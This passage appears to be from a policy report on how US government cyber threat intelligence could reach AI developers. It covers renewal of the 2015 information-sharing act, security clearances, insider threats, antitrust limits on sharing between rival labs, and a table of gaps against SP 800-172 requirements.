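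Mitch and colleagues describe a proposal that developers should always report back after receiving a tearline, but another provision of the act bars agencies from making their sharing conditional on a company providing indicators. An agency could ask six developers to search for a domain and report the result, but it could not cut off a developer that found something and withheld the details. The act also does not give developers a right to any particular intelligence. It requires agencies to have procedures for sharing, including sharing classified indicators with people who have clearances, and leaves them to decide what to release.

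Congress has renewed the act through a series of short extensions. After the act first lapsed on September 30, 2025, Congress extended it until the end of January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it until September 30, 2026. On September 2, the president signed a stopgap funding law (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that this law moved the act's expiry to December 11. That date still stood on November 23, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

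The House has passed a defense bill that would renew the act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the bill would add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain its ability to share indicators in real time. Thirty-five business associations wrote to congressional leaders to support it. But a Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed in July, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and debate still had not begun by early November. Senator Rand Paul also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

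If the act lapsed, sharing would remain legal, and the act would still protect what companies had already shared. The harm would come from companies' doubts about the legal risk of new sharing. If a developer then discovered a fake recruiter like the one in the earlier example, its lawyers might want to read each warning before it went to competitors, which would give the recruiter a few more days to operate.

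### Who may receive a warning

To get a facility clearance, a company needs a sponsor, normally an agency or a cleared contractor that wants it to do classified work. It cannot apply on its own, even if it believes foreign spies are targeting it. The government also examines foreign ownership and influence, which may make clearance harder to get for developers that have taken money from funds owned by Gulf states. The Department of Homeland Security has sponsored clearances for some private employees who protect critical infrastructure but do not work on a classified contract. That might be a better precedent for AI developers, who need a few people to read threat reports and may have no other classified work.

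AI developers have been hiring former intelligence agency staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation published on November 24, which reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and Anthropic from the US intelligence community. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, the former head of NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

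Hiring former officials helps a developer act on warnings but does little to help it receive them. Former officials know how states recruit spies and whom to call in Washington. They can also explain to a board why a vague warning deserves attention, which might have helped the Democratic National Committee respond several months sooner. But they no longer receive new intelligence, and even those who still have a clearance need a current reason to see a report. If they do see one, they are not allowed to share it with uncleared colleagues.

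Some of the new staff watch for threats from inside the company. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it had been targeted by people "seeking employment under false identities", and warned that state-backed actors might put pressure on employees after they joined. An agency that has identified a false applicant or a recruiter could help a great deal, because there may be no sign on the developer's own network until the person has started work.

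In a criminal case from October, an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. If the accusation is true, no list of hostile domains would have exposed him. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent US resident, and some campaigners have called for closer scrutiny of AI companies' foreign staff. Such cases do not show how common insider spying is among foreign employees, or that citizens can't be bribed or blackmailed.

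The DIB CS Program restricts warnings to citizens, which excludes permanent residents as well as foreigners on temporary visas. The government can make individual exceptions if the company shows that it will protect the information. A better arrangement for AI developers might let everyone in the SOC search for the hostile domain but show only citizens the explanation of the warning.

Competition law matters because the companies a developer most needs to warn are its rivals. The 2015 act allows competitors to exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law, but it does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. One developer can tell another which accounts it suspects of distillation, provided the information counts as an indicator. If the two then agreed never to sell to a particular company, their legal position would be less certain than if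 each decided for itself. This is one reason the Frontier Model Forum's director has asked the government for clearer guidance.

### The gaps, requirement by requirement

The table below uses the six requirements from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. The AI developer it describes has no Pentagon contract, since a contract would give the developer access to NSA's services. For contractors, the table shows what they can get if they are eligible and sign up, though most have not signed up.

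Some of the gaps are smaller than they look, because contractors themselves have no right to advance warning of an attack, and DCISE does not keep a team of hunters ready for each of its 1,300 members. CISA can help a private company hunt for intruders if the company asks, but an AI developer would want to agree beforehand on what the team may access, because a hunt near the weights could create a new way to steal them. The lack of a single place to report back is more serious. A developer that finds a suspicious domain could tell the FBI, CISA, NSA or other developers, but no agency is responsible for combining the responses and sending the result to all of them.

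| Requirement | What a defense contractor can use | Nearest source for an AI developer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6.1e: run a SOC | DIBNet warnings and DCISE's 24-hour hotline | Commercial security firms, the IT-ISAC, other developers' security teams | A government contact, day and night, who knows how AI developers' systems work |
| 3.11.1e: use threat intelligence in risk assessment | DCISE's reports on targeted technologies, NSA's non-public reports | Public advisories, RAND's reports, commercial intelligence | Advance warning that a state has made a developer a target, and cleared analysts to read the details |
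| 3.11.2e: hunt for threats | DCISE's reports on APT groups, meetings with its analysts | Published hunting advice, such as that on Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM | Knowledge of how states go after weights, and a government hunt team with terms agreed in advance |
| 3.11.3e: use automation and analytics | DCISE³, DC3 ENSITE, NSA's DNS filter | Commercial tools, the developer's own models | A service that checks the developer's traffic against secret indicators |
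| 3.11.5e: reassess security solutions | New threat reports, NSA's scans and penetration tests | Software fixes that come through Gold Eagle, private red teams | Notice that a state can already defeat a product the developer relies on |
| 3.14.6e: use outside indicators and mitigations | DIBNet's indicators, some of them derived from classified sources | Automated Indicator Sharing, the distillation advisory, the Frontier Model Forum | Non-public indicators of intrusions into developers' networks, and one agency to which developers report matches |
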